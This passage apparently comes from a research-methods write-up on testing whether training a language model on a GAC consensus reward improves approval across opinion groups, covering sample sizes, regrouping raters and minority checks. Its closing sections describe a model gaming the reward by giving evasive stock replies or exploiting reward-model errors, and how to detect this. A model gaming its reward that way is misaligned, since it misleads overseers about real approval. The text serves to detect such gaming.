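The trial is a good reason to consider another rule when choosing several principles or summarising what raters said. It is weaker evidence about GAC as a reward for single answers, because a single answer has to serve every camp, while a summary can include a comment for each. Polis's summary also includes statements that distinguish the groups, so the trial did not isolate the bridging score. Venkat adds that the social choice method still needs theoretical work before it is ready for real consultations.

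### Testing a trained model

A developer who wants to know whether GAC improves a model needs to compare a model trained on GAC with one trained on average approval. Both should start from the same model and use the same prompts, raters and votes, differing only in how the reward combines the votes. Collective Constitutional AI did not include such a comparison.

If the two rewards rank enough pairs of answers differently to justify the training runs, the developer should train several models with each reward, using different random seeds. Log GAC and average approval have different scales, so the developer should also adjust the penalty $\beta$ until models trained with either reward move equally far from the starting model.

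**Approval among new raters.** Raters who took no part in training vote on answers to new prompts, without knowing which model wrote them. They also vote on the anchor items, and those votes are used to assign them to the opinion groups from training. Before seeing any votes, the developer should choose approval in the less satisfied group as the main measure. Overall approval and factual accuracy are also measured, to check whether any gain in that group came with losses elsewhere.

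To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 65% in one group, the developer needs about 1,470 independent votes for each model. If each rater casts 20 votes and those votes have a correlation of 0.1, the developer needs about 4,250 votes for each model, or 213 raters from that group. Having the same raters judge both models' answers to the same prompts can reduce the number of votes needed.

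The developer then clusters the new raters from scratch, with different numbers of groups, and also divides them by traits such as age or politics. A real improvement should appear under most of these divisions. If it appears only with the groups from training, the model has learned to please those groups. The developer can also check pairwise disagreement, which doesn't require groups.

The developer needs to check small minorities separately, with enough raters from each one it knows about. It can also add a simulated bloc of 5% to the training votes, refit the reward model, and count how many answers change order.

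**Evasive answers.** Asking a language model how vague each answer is isn't enough. When Dong and colleagues tried this on policies designed to sound vaguer or clearer than they were, the model ranked them in nearly the reverse of the correct order. For answers that make a recommendation, the developer can instead ask raters what the answer implies in several concrete cases and measure how much the raters disagree.

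That measure doesn't work for an answer like C, which explains both sides. Raters would rightly say that it neither supports nor opposes a ban on delivery vans, so the formula would give it the highest possible ambiguity. A better test here is whether readers can state the main arguments of each side afterwards. The developer should also compare refusal rates and check how the reward model scores a stock reply such as "This is a complex issue with many perspectives." If the stock reply scores higher than useful answers, the developer should fix the reward before training further.

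**The reward model may overestimate approval.** It might predict 90% approval in each of two groups, for a GAC of 0.81, when real approval is only 60% in each, for a GAC of 0.36. To find such errors, the developer collects votes on the answers with the highest predicted scores, since training will have pushed the model towards them, and on a random sample of answers for comparison.

The developer should repeat this at several points during training. At first, predicted and real approval will probably rise together. If predicted approval keeps rising while real approval in any group falls, the model has started to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The developer should then go back to the last version before the fall.
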